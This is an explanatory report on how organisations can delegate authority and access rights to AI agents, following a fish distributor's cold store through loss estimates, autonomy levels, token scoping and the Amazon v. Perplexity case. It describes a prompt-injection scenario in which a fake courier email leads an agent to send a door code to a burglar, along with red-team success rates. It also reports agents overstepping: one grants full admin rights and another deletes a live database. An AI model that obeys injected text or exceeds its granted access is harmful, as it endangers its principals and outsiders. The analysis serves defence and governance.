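Finally, some of the losses fall on other people. Thawed fish could make customers ill, so the distributor will delegate too much if its calculation includes only its own costs. Helmut Bester's *Externalities, Communication and the Allocation of Decision Rights* analyses decisions that impose costs on others within an organization. It concludes that if a contract can assign only decision rights, control should go to whoever has the most at stake. An AI agent bears none of the losses. For actions that could harm outsiders, the distributor should at least include their losses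 in the calculation.

### An expected-loss formula

For actions that can go badly wrong, a more useful estimate multiplies four things:

**expected loss = p × (1 − c) × L × (1 − r)**

Here p is the chance that the agent takes a wrong action, c is the chance that a person or a system catches it in time, L is the loss, and r is the share of it that the principal can recover.

If an agent has a 1% chance of placing a wrong $4,000 order, with no check beforehand and 90% of the money recoverable, the expected loss is 0.01 × $4,000 × 0.1 = $4. If it has a 0.01% chance of choosing a refrigeration setting that ruins $500,000 of stock, again with no check and nothing recoverable, the expected loss is 0.0001 × $500,000 = $50. The bad setting is a hundred times less likely than the wrong order, but it justifies more than twelve times as much spending on prevention. A distributor that couldn't survive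 losing the stock should give that risk even more weight.

An added freedom is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the increase in expected loss. Suppose the distributor raises the limit on cod orders from 80 cases to 480. If a wrong order is for the full limit, L rises from $8,000 to $48,000. With the same 1% and 90%, the expected loss rises from $8 to $48 per order, so the higher limit is worthwhile only if bulk discounts save more than $40 on an average order. This calculation understates the added loss, since a supplier is less likely to take back 480 cases of fish than 80.

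The size of a loss is usually easier to estimate than its probability. The overreach rates from UnderSpecBench can't serve as p, because most of its instructions were deliberately vague. An approval step doesn't justify a high c if the clerk studies only one order in ten. Small values of p are especially hard to establish. After 300 refrigeration settings without a failure, the distributor could be 95% confident only that the chance of failure is below about 1%, so the expected loss could still be about $5,000 per setting. Lowering that bound to 0.01% would take about 30,000 settings without a failure. Fitting a controller that refuses dangerous settings is much easier, and it cuts the expected loss whatever p is.

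### How errors add up over many steps

An agent that gets each choice right 99% of the time will get all the choices right in a twenty-choice task about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). Over the cold store's 200 weekly actions, the figure falls to 13%. To get all twenty choices right 99% of the time, the agent would have to get each one right about 99.95% of the time.

Multiplying like this assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that an error in one choice doesn't change the chance of an error in another. That is doubtful for an agent that carries the same record, and any misunderstanding in it, from step to step. If each of twenty choices is right 99% of the time, the chance that all of them are right could be anywhere from 80% to 99%. It is 80% if errors never occur together, because a fifth of the tasks then contain a single mistake. It is 99% if errors always occur together, because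 one task in a hundred then has all twenty choices wrong. The average number of errors per task is 0.2 in both cases.

The cod order was closer to the second extreme, because one misread form led to all the later mistakes. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, warns that errors and failures of oversight may spread this way through successive stages, but gives no estimate of how often this happens. Software can also repeat an error very fast, which is how the trading firm Knight Capital lost hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour in 2012.

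Agents correct some errors along the way, because a later tool call may return a result that conflicts with them. This would make 82% too pessimistic a forecast of the final result. But in Liu and colleagues' tests, agents often carried on after a tool had returned evidence of a problem, which suggests not relying too heavily on such corrections.

Because errors cluster, the distributor benefits more from checks at the points where one mistake would spread. Checking the quantity before the first order also protects the payment, the entry code and the refrigeration setting. Twenty light checks spread evenly over the task would take more work and might all miss the same wrong number.

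### When many institutions use the same model

Errors can also be correlated between organizations. Suppose 100 distributors buy peas from one wholesaler, and each has an agent with a random error of 10 cases. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is only 100 cases. If all the agents run on the same model and make the same error in the same week, it is 1,000 cases. In general, the variance of the total for n agents is

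n × s² × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors. Even a modest ρ of 0.2 gives a standard deviation of about 456 cases. A shared bias doesn't cancel at all, so if every agent orders five cases too many, the wholesaler faces 500 extra cases every week.

None of the distributors would notice this in its own figures. Each still has an expected loss of 125 against 900, so each is right to delegate for its own peas. The harm falls on the wholesaler and on whoever goes short when the wholesaler runs out.

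The same is true of rare disasters. If 100 cold stores each run a 0.01% risk of losing $500,000 of stock, the group's expected loss is $5,000 whether or not the failures are linked. If the failures are independent, the chance that some store loses its stock is about 1%, and the others can probably supply its customers. If the failures are fully shared, the chance of a loss is only 0.01%, but all the stores would lose their stock together, at a cost of $50 million, and none would have fish to sell. That difference would matter a great deal to an insurer or a regulator.

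Distributors that use the same model won't necessarily make the same errors, because their instructions, tools, records and limits differ. But a supplier's new order form reaches all of its customers at about the same time, and a model update may too, so either could cause errors at many distributors at once. Correlated errors also matter within a single institution that uses one AI system to check another. A checker that catches 90% of errors in general may catch far fewer of those made by a copy of itself, so the value of c in the formula should come from tests on the mistakes of the agent being checked.

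### When discretion lowers the risk

Added discretion can also reduce risk, because a fixed rule takes wrong actions too, and repeats them whenever the same conditions arise. The 900 in the pea example comes entirely from a rule that ignores circumstances. If a supplier recalls a contaminated batch of cod, a standing order will keep buying it, whereas an agent that reads the recall notice can stop.

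This can reverse the result for refrigeration too. Suppose that each day there is a 0.1% chance that a door sticks open or a compressor weakens, and that a controller fixed at −20 °C would then lose the $500,000 of stock. An agent that detected the warming and saved the stock half the time would avoid an expected loss of $250 a day. If the agent also chooses one setting a day, and each choice adds the earlier expected loss of $50, using the agent reduces the overall expected loss by $200 a day.

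The strength of this argument depends on how well agents handle circumstances nobody foresaw, which are also the hardest to test. In Liu and colleagues' tests, agents did worst when sources of information contradicted each other, and a failing cold store is likely to produce contradictory readings. The comparison with a rigid rule is also a little unfair, since few sensible distributors would run a freezer without an alarm. An alarm that phones an engineer might save the stock nearly as often as an agent would, and it couldn't ruin the stock by setting the wrong temperature.

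Economic models tend to favour limited discretion. Alonso and Matouschek describe firms that let division managers decide on investments up to a certain size and leave larger ones to their superiors. They show that when the bias is small, such a threshold is best under almost all common assumptions about how circumstances vary. In their model, giving the agent complete freedom is never best.

Being unsure about the agent doesn't necessarily mean the principal should set a narrower range, however. Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026), in *Robust Delegation*, look for the limits that give the best worst-case result when the principal is unsure what the agent prefers. For a decision along a single scale, such as a quantity or a temperature, the best choice is still one unbroken range, but it may be wider than expected and can even include actions the principal would never choose. If an agent tends to choose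 less than the situation needs, a limit set at the principal's own maximum may be too restrictive.

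## Choosing which actions to hand over

An agent doesn't need the same freedom in everything it does. For each action, the distributor can choose among four arrangements:

1. The agent advises. It recommends 40 cases of cod, and the purchasing clerk places the order.
2. The agent prepares the action for approval. It fills in the order form, and the clerk checks the form and submits it.
3. The agent acts within a mandate. It places the order itself if the order meets limits that the ordering system checks, and otherwise asks the clerk.
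4. The agent acts freely and reports. It places whatever order it judges best, and the clerk reads about it afterwards.

When an agent prepares orders instead of only giving advice, the clerk saves some typing but loses a chance to notice a wrong total. Organizations can make this change without deciding to. Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, points out that when an agent drafts a message in the same window from which an employee can send it, "recommendation quietly shades into execution".

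Scales like this predate language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank defined for the remote control of undersea equipment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. An operator directs the work and asks the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work and can take over at any time. A consultant mostly gives feedback. The agent contacts an approver only about specified risky steps, and an observer can only watch.

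Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple task. Holmström similarly writes that "capability is not authority", because an agent that handles routine cases well may mishandle an exception that looks just like them. Capability still matters, since a better agent makes fewer mistakes, but it doesn't determine how much freedom the agent should have.

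Feng and colleagues assign one level to a whole agent. This is too coarse for the cold store, where the same agent moves delivery slots and sets the temperature for $500,000 of stock.

### Six tests for an action

The distributor can choose an arrangement by asking six questions about each action:

1. Can anyone undo it, how quickly and at what cost?
2. How large is the loss if the agent gets it wrong?
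3. Who bears the loss?
4. Does the effect stay on one object, or does it spread through a shared control?
5. Can a person or a program check the result?
6. Is there time for a person to review it?

If a mistake would do little harm, the agent can act freely and report. If a mistake could do more harm, a mandate works when someone can write the limit as a rule that a program can check. Approval works when the decision takes human judgment, the prepared form shows the reviewer enough to judge it, and there is time for a review. Advice is best when a person would have to work through the question anyway, especially if serious harm would fall on outsiders.

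| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Possible loss, and who bears it | What it affects | Can anyone check it? | Time for review | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a delivery slot | Yes, until the van leaves | A late delivery; the distributor | One delivery | Yes, from the confirmation | Hours | Acts freely and reports |
| Order cod from a listed supplier | Usually, until the van is loaded | $8,000 at twice the usual quantity; the distributor | One order | Yes, against past orders | Hours | Acts within a mandate |
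| Set the room temperature | The setting yes, thawed stock no | $500,000; mainly the distributor | Everything in the room | Yes, from the thermometers | Sometimes minutes | Acts within a mandate |
| Change the reordering formula | The formula yes, its past orders only partly | Weeks of wrong orders; the distributor | All frozen goods | Yes, by running it on last year's sales | Days | Prepares it for approval |
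| Sell fish that warmed during a breakdown | No, once someone has eaten it | Illness; customers | Every customer supplied | Poorly, since unsafe fish can look sound | A day or so | Advises |

The tests can conflict. A bad temperature setting could cause enough loss to justify requiring human approval, but a compressor may fail at three in the morning, when an approver may be unavailable. A mandate is the better choice here because the refrigeration controller can enforce the permitted temperature range at any hour.

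Reversibility can also mislead when considered alone. Nobody can unsend an email confirming a delivery time, but a mistake in one rarely matters. The relevant measure is the loss that remains after any attempt to undo the action, as in the expected-loss formula.

### How Singapore's framework applies similar tests

The most detailed official guidance on these choices is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The government announced the first version on 22 January 2026 in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA published the current version, 1.5, on 20 May and updated it on 5 June. Version 1.5 adds risk factors for complex systems and for agents supplied by other companies, and advice on managing changes. Further revisions are likely. According to CNA's *Singapore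 government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026), the government said in October that it was reviewing its frameworks for increasingly autonomous agents.

IMDA defines four levels of human involvement, which draw on the five levels proposed by Feng and colleagues. At the first level, which gives the agent the least autonomy, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as any payment. At the third, it needs approval only for critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, people approve none of the agent's actions but may audit them afterwards.

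IMDA's risk factors overlap with most of the six tests. They include the tolerance for error, the range of actions available to the agent and reversibility. IMDA notes that an action may be hard to reverse because it creates obligations, as a sale or a contract does. But the list has no separate entry for who bears the loss, so a distributor using it to decide about the warmed fish would have to add that question.

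IMDA also suggests requiring approval for irreversible actions, such as sending communications and making payments. Applying this to every email and invoice would give the clerk more requests than they could review, and IMDA itself warns that continuous oversight becomes impractical at scale. Its suggestion to refuse actions by default when supervisors are unreachable would not suit the refrigeration, which needs its fallback setting instead.

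Dayos, an automation software company in one of IMDA's case studies, replaced its internal IT ticketing system with an agent. Dayos first scored each type of ticket on how severe and how reversible a mistake would be, and on how feasible human review was. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, including password resets and access requests, without an engineer. The user confirms the proposed fix, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. People handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

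Dayos saves $121,000 a year in licensing costs, but the case study gives no error rates. It also classifies access requests as fully reversible, which is questionable. An administrator can withdraw access in seconds, but this won't recover files that the wrong person has already copied, and an audit days later would be too late to prevent the copying. The reversibility test should cover what an action makes possible as well as the action itself. In the cold store, an entry code is easy to cancel, but cancelling it won't undo a burglary by someone who has already used it.

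### Whether a ban on full autonomy helps

The central claim of *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) of the AI company Hugging Face, is that the more control people cede to an agent, the more risk they face. They considered how rising autonomy affects fourteen values, and expect mixed effects on efficiency but growing risks to privacy, safety and security. They find no clear benefit from full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, and recommend systems that keep some human control instead.

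The paper supports this with a nuclear false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. The example supports keeping people in charge of decisions that could be catastrophic, but it offers little evidence about smaller ones, such as ordering fish. The rest of the analysis draws on earlier research and product descriptions, and doesn't measure how often harm occurs at each level.

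Their scale measures how much of the program the model controls. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between paths, selects tools and their inputs, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top, it writes and runs new code. The cold store's agent is one level below the top, whether it submits its own orders or waits for the clerk, because the scale doesn't include approvals. The ban therefore doesn't help the distributor choose between a mandate and an approval step. Mitchell and colleagues say the risk of a partly autonomous system depends on its tasks and on how humans are involved, but they don't say which kind of involvement suits which task.

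It is also unclear which agents the ban covers. An agent reaches the top of the scale by creating and executing new code, which coding agents such as Codex do routinely. But Mitchell and colleagues elsewhere define full autonomy as doing so "beyond predefined constraints", which might exclude Codex when it works inside its sandbox. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify agents, repeats the view that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Depending on the definition, the ban covers a whole class of popular products or possibly nothing yet on the market.

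Feng and colleagues' scale can rank agents in the opposite order from Mitchell and colleagues' scale. A coding agent that asks before every command has little autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale, while an agent that can only use a calculator has a lot if it runs unsupervised in the background. Mitchell and colleagues' scale tracks what an agent could make its software do, while Feng and colleagues' tracks how often a person takes part, and a deployer needs to know both.

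The reasoning behind the ban gives some guidance for agents below the top level. Mitchell and colleagues observe that if developers control the code available to an agent, they can block particular actions, such as contacting outsiders. An agent that can write and run its own code may find a way around the block. The distributor should therefore be reluctant to give its agent a general tool for running code when a few fixed tools for orders and payments would do.

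### Approving a range of actions in advance

Most of the cold store's routine work falls between full autonomy and constant approval. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose that institutions approve a range of actions in advance, which they call a delegation envelope. The agent acts alone inside the envelope and asks at its boundary. Outside it, the agent must refer the matter to someone or do nothing. An action is inside the envelope if it fits the request, rests on acceptable evidence, follows a permitted procedure and is within the agent's institutional authority.

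In their example, an agent has to rebook a business trip because a meeting has moved. It may place a hold on a new fare by itself if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the price rises by no more than $200. It must use the current travel policy and flight availability data less than 15 minutes old. A person must still approve the purchase, so the agent handles only the urgent, reversible part. The cold store could do the same for large orders if a supplier lets the agent reserve fish until the clerk confirms.

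Since an agent often can't be certain that the conditions hold, Armesto and Kolb let it act only if the probability that they all hold is at least α(R), where R is the severity of the action. The threshold α never falls as severity rises. They don't say how to set it, but a simple method is to require approval when the expected loss from a mistake exceeds the cost of a review. If a review costs $5 and catches every mistake, the agent should act alone only when

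**probability of being right ≥ 1 − (cost of review ÷ loss from a mistake)**.

For a $4,000 cod order with 90% of the money recoverable, the loss is $400 and the reliability threshold is 98.75%. For a temperature setting that could ruin $500,000 of stock, the threshold is 99.999%. It isn't practical to establish such reliability through trial runs. Nor can the agent's own confidence establish it, since an agent that has overlooked a change of units may be quite sure of its order. Severe actions therefore need a fixed limit.

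Armesto and Kolb also show that checking each action separately is not enough. An institution may let someone draft and approve payments, but not approve a payment they drafted themselves. Similarly, if the limit for cod is 80 cases per order, an agent that misreads the stock level can place six permitted orders and buy 480 cases, so the mandate also needs a limit on the weekly total.

The proposal is conceptual. Armesto and Kolb suggest ways to test it but report no trial showing that envelopes prevent harm. In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore and industry partners published a framework that uses a similar mechanism in finance. Before an agent acts, checkpoints compare each proposed action with the agent's mandate and risk limits, and record it. Companies have begun testing this in areas including payments and wealth management, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards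 framework for AI agents in finance* (2026).

### Authority that adapts

A fixed mandate can become outdated when demand, suppliers or the model changes. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) that oversight should adapt to the task. In their view, delegation transfers authority, responsibility and accountability as well as dividing up work. They list eleven task characteristics that bear on delegation, including criticality, reversibility and verifiability (how easily someone can check the result). They think fixed checks can work in stable conditions, but in uncertain ones they would have people step in as problems arise instead of at checkpoints chosen beforehand.

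They also want agents to question instructions that break no rule but look wrong in context. An agent with this habit might have asked why the cod order cost twelve times the usual amount. But Ji and colleagues' tests showed that current agents often fail to ask when they should, so the distributor shouldn't depend on this habit. A fixed rule can provide some of the same protection. IMDA suggests requiring approval for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.

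Holmström and IMDA hold that accountability for what an agent does stays with people rather than moving to the agent. Their disagreement with Tomašev and colleagues' framework may be smaller than it looks, because the framework also covers delegation to humans, who can accept responsibility in a way that software can't.

Holmström argues that an agent's authority should change through periodic renegotiation. Each recurring task gets a "delegation contract", an internal record of what the agent may do, what evidence it needs, when it must stop and who is accountable. Granting more autonomy requires a new authorization, even if the agent has performed well. Reviews are triggered by incidents, new models, data sources or policies, and unexplained changes in how often staff override the agent. The review may renew, narrow or withdraw the agent's authority. IMDA similarly recommends a light review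 for small changes to prompts and a full one for model updates.

Frequent reviews cost money, and staff who must do one after every update may start approving updates without checking them. A saved set of test cases, including an order form that counts in crates, would make each review cheaper. In October 2026, Singapore released a starter kit for testing the tools agents use, the data they access and the decisions they make (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*).

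Whether an auditor can check an agent's changing authority depends on how it changes. Suppose an auditor asks in March whether the agent was allowed to order 80 cases of cod on 12 January. If the distributor keeps dated versions of its delegation contract, the auditor can look up the one in force that day. If a fixed rule adjusts the limit, for example by halving it whenever two stock records disagree, the auditor also needs a log of those records. But if a model decides case by case how much freedom the agent deserves, the log can show only what the model decided, and the auditor has no standard for judging whether the decision was correct. Tomašev and colleagues' adaptive oversight is therefore auditable only if people set the rules for adapting it beforehand.

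Armesto and Kolb prove that if every condition in an envelope stays the same or becomes stricter, the agent gains no new permitted actions. The distributor could therefore let the agent's authority shrink automatically but require a named person to approve any expansion. Adding a tool would count as an expansion, because the proof doesn't cover new tools. Automatic shrinking also needs exceptions, because an agent that loses authority over the refrigeration during a breakdown can't save the stock.

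## Granting an agent access rights and withdrawing them

A mandate protects the cold store only if the agent cannot bypass it. The ordering system may reject an order for 480 cases of cod, but an agent that also has an administrator's login can raise the limit first. In the expected-loss formula, instructions mostly affect p, the chance of a wrong action, while access caps L, the loss a wrong action can cause. That cap holds even if the agent follows somebody else's instructions in an email.

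Suppose the cold store gets ten deliveries a week, many outside office hours, and the agent has to let the couriers in. The agent only needs to create short-lived entry codes for the loading dock. The easiest solution is to give it the facility manager's login to the door system, but that would also let it open every door, create codes with no end date and lock out other staff.

### How delegated access works

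Many online services can give a program part of a person's access without revealing the person's password. The usual standard is OAuth, which people meet when one app asks for permission to read their calendar in another. At the cold store it could work like this:

1. The facility manager signs in to the door system directly, so the agent never receives the password.
2. The door system lists the rights the agent has requested, and the manager agrees to them.
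3. The door system issues a token to the agent. The token has a scope, which is the set of actions it permits (creating codes for the loading dock that last two hours at most), and an expiry (Sunday night).
4. When a courier is due at 6 p.m. on Thursday, the agent presents the token and requests a code that works from 5 to 7.
5. The door system checks that the token is genuine, that it hasn't expired, that nobody has revoked it and that its scope covers the request. Then it creates the code.
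6. If something goes wrong before Sunday, the manager revokes the token, and the door system stops accepting it.

Real scopes are often coarser than this. If the door system offers only "view codes" and "manage codes", the distributor needs a small program that holds the broad token and passes on only the agent's requests that fit the limits. A token with wider rights than its job requires is dangerous even if nobody intends the agent to use it. At the software company PocketOS, an agent used such a token to delete the live database.

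Revocation may also be slower than step 6 suggests. Some services check a token with its issuer each time they receive it, so revocation is immediate. Others check only the token's signature and expiry date. This is faster, but they keep accepting a revoked token until it expires, so engineers usually make such tokens expire quickly, perhaps after an hour, and have the agent keep renewing them. At the cold store's normal pace, the agent could take one or two more actions during an hour's delay. An agent stuck in a loop could make hundreds of requests in that time, so the door system should also limit the number of codes per day.

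Withdrawing access can also cause problems. If the manager cancels every code while a van is on its way, the fish may thaw outside a locked door. The manager should therefore be able to stop the agent from creating new codes without cancelling the ones that couriers are about to use.

### Borrowing the whole account

Agents that work through a web browser often skip these steps. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, describe agents that take over a browser in which the user has already signed in, or reuse the cookies that keep a user signed in. The website then can't easily tell the agent from the person, and gives it everything the person can do. For the door system, the difference looks like this:

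| | Manager's login | Token for dock codes |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | All of them, including the cold room | The loading dock |
| Longest code | No end date | Two hours |
| Who appears in the log | The manager | The agent, acting for the manager |
| How to withdraw it | Change the manager's password | Revoke the token |

Developers of consumer agents have mostly addressed the risk that somebody steals the password. Meta says it keeps Muse users' credentials in secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The AI company Perplexity says that login details for its Comet browser, whose built-in assistant can shop for the user, stay on the user's device (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Both arrangements make theft harder, but neither limits what the agent can do once it has signed in, including spending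 money.

### Passing access to a second agent

The cold store's agent might leave delivery times to a second agent run by the courier company. The quick way to let that agent create door codes is to send it the token. Most tokens work for whoever holds them, so the second agent would get all of the first agent's rights, and the door system would record its actions under the first agent's name. The manager also couldn't revoke one agent's access without revoking the other's.

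It is safer for the first agent to ask the door system to exchange its token for a narrower one. The new token might permit a single code for one van on Thursday evening, and record both agents and the manager who authorized the first. Each exchange should only remove rights. The new token shouldn't outlast the old one, and revoking the old one should cancel every token derived from it.

A narrower token also helps when the first agent fails to pass on an instruction. The second agent knows only what the first agent told it, which may not include the rule that couriers must stay out of the cold room. If its codes open only the loading dock, the omission does much less damage.

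### The confused deputy

An agent can do harm with a valid token even when it is the right agent to hold it. Norm Hardy described the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) with the example of a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, on a commercial computer shared by many customers. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept usage statistics, and users could name a file for its debugging output. One user gave it the name of the billing file, which was in the same folder. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

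The compiler had some rights of its own and used others on behalf of its users, but it had no way to separate the two. Hardy proposed combining the name of a file with the right to write to it, so that users could direct the compiler only to files they could already change.

An AI agent is easier to confuse than a compiler because anyone who can get text in front of it can try. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Suppose the agent gets an email that seems to come from the courier, saying that the driver has changed and asking it to text the code to a new number. The agent creates a code for the loading dock and sends it to a burglar. The checks in step 5 work as designed but don't stop this, because the token is genuine and creating the code is well within the agent's scope.

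Hardy's remedy is hard to apply here because the manager's instruction and the courier's email reach the model as parts of one prompt. Nothing in the prompt reliably ties a sentence to the rights of whoever wrote it. The distributor can restore some of the separation outside the model. The door system could send codes only to the number that the courier company registered in advance, even if the agent supplies a different one. Or the distributor could deny the agent that reads email the right to create codes, and let it pass only a van number and a time to a program that has that right.

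Models differ widely in how well they resist these attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests that it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against coding agents with browser tools. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or a leak of private data. When an automated check reviewed each action, no attack succeeded against three recent Claude models, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the check, the rates were 0.09% on average for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the difference seems to come from the models rather than the check.

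Anthropic sells one of the products in this comparison, and OpenAI updated its automated check after the test. Even if none of the 720 attempts had succeeded, the true success rate could still be about 0.4%, or higher because the attempts repeated only 72 scenarios. Real attackers can also keep inventing new scenarios. The results are a reason to choose the model carefully, but the rule about registered phone numbers would stop the burglar even if the model were fooled every time.

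### Agents that change access rights

The agent at the cold store grants access rights as well as using them, since each door code it issues lets somebody in. Anthropic describes a mistake in granting access at its own offices. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role that gave full administrative control of the company's cloud account. The automated check detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

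The feedback an agent gets is likely one reason for such a choice. The next step fails with an error if the agent grants a role that is too narrow, but everything works if the role is too broad, just as the order for 480 cases of cod got an ordinary confirmation number. These errors therefore push the agent toward granting too much access.

An agent that manages access should choose from a short list of roles that people have prepared. No role should include the right to grant further rights, and the agent should not be able to change its own rights. A person can approve the rare request that no role on the list fits. At the cold store, the agent could issue a courier code but not a staff badge.

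The rights an agent grants to others can also outlast its own. When the manager revokes the agent's token, door codes the agent has already issued may keep working. If those codes had no end date, ten deliveries a week with one code each would leave about 520 working codes after a year, and former drivers might still have any of them. If each code expired after two hours, there would seldom be more than one working at a time. The door system should also record which agent issued each code, so that the manager can find and cancel all of that agent's codes after an incident.

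### Proving whose agent it is

An ordinary token identifies the program that uses it, but doesn't necessarily show that the program is an AI agent or who is responsible for it. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South and colleagues proposed adding this information to OAuth and to OpenID Connect, a related standard for confirming who a person is. Their scheme uses three tokens. The first identifies the user, the second identifies and describes the agent, and the third records that the user has authorized the agent, for which tasks and until when. A service can check all three before it accepts a request, and an auditor can later trace the action to a person.

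South and colleagues also want software to translate limits written in plain language into access rules. This would save work, but any mistranslation would become part of the rules, so the manager should read them before they take effect. A proof of authorization also does not show that the agent is doing what its principal wants, since all three tokens would have been valid even when the burglar got the door code.

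In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents, and asked for comments by April. The paper proposes a project to demonstrate how organizations could apply existing standards, including OAuth, to their agents. It is an early step and imposes no requirements.

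### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent that can prove who sent it still needs the service's permission to enter. The main legal test of this in the United States is Amazon's lawsuit over Perplexity's Comet. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click. The browser on the user's device then communicates with Amazon.

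Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant a label that would have let Amazon identify and block it. On 31 October 2025, a lawyer for Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop sending agents into the store covertly and accused the company of persistently refusing to operate transparently (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued a few days later under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and its Californian equivalent.

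In March 2026, a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. It barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required Perplexity to destroy the data they had collected. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the judge relied on an earlier case that Facebook had won against Power Ventures. The Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, suspended the injunction during the appeal.

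On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted the block on Perplexity's assistant altogether. The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the court reasoned that this word refers to a person, while the assistant is a tool. It also reasoned that the user had accessed Amazon, because the requests came from the user's browser and not from Perplexity's servers. The court worried, too, that Amazon's reading could criminalize people who simply use an AI browser. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest request and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

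The ruling doesn't give users a general right to send agents wherever they can go themselves. The court said it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and its reasoning depends on how Comet works. Ropes & Gray warn that a court might treat an agent differently if it contacts a website directly from its developer's servers. Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), and OpenAI's Dots have their own cloud computers. An agent that works for the cold store day and night would probably run in a cloud too, so the ruling may not cover it.

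The court also left Amazon free to restrict access through its terms of service. In comments appended to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman points out that if the user is the one accessing the site, Amazon may be able to sue the user. A contract claim can succeed even when a hacking claim fails. LinkedIn lost an appeal under the anti-hacking law against hiQ, a company that collected public profiles, but later won $500,000 and a permanent injunction after a court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

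Amazon has since turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before, and it now tells Muse's users that access by an unauthorized agent breaks the conditions they agreed to. Constantin reports that Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse.

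### Who should decide

Perplexity compares its assistant to a human one and, according to Customer Experience Dive, accuses Amazon of not believing in a customer's "right to hire labor". Pattison and colleagues similarly argue that if a user is entitled to use a service, an agent acting for that user needs no entitlement of its own, so there should be a strong presumption against blocking it. They add that agents should identify their purpose and the person they act for, that platforms should disclose how they treat agents, and that any restriction should address a concrete harm by the least restrictive means available.

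The comparison with a human assistant is weakest where an agent does things that no human would. A purchasing clerk might check a supplier's fish prices twice a day, but an agent could check every minute, and thousands of customers might each have one. Pattison and colleagues accept that agents can work this way, but say developers can also restrict them to what their principals could do themselves. That would be a reason to limit the number of requests rather than ban agents.

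Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity claimed that Comet endangered customers' data and disguised automated activity as human browsing, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Retail Insight Network reported Amazon's further claims that it had incurred significant costs in tracking and blocking the agent, and that Perplexity had released new versions to avoid detection. Amazon makes similar objections to Muse, and argues that shopping agents should respect a store's refusal just as food delivery apps should respect a restaurant's.

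The security objection is plausible, given how often prompt injections still succeed against some models. The cost objection is weaker, because part of the cost comes from detecting agents that don't identify themselves. An agent that did would be easy to recognize and to block, which gives its developer a reason to hide it. Amazon also has a commercial interest, because an agent that goes straight to the right product may ignore the sponsored ones. Advertising brought Amazon $68 billion last year, about 10% of its revenue, according to TechSpot.

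Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, look for a rule that would deal with both sides' incentives. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have an automated proxy use privileges the holder already has. The user can revoke this authority, the agent acts under the user's identity, and it gains no privileges that the user lacks. Their economic model compares three ways of assigning control:

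- If the platform decides, it can shut out agents after users and developers have spent money adapting them to its site. Users and developers foresee this and invest too little.
- If the user decides, that threat disappears. But developers don't bear all the harm their agents cause to the platform and other people, so they invest too little in safety.
- Under certified delegation, the platform must admit agents that meet a verifiable standard for authorization, security, record-keeping and request rates, and may refuse the rest.

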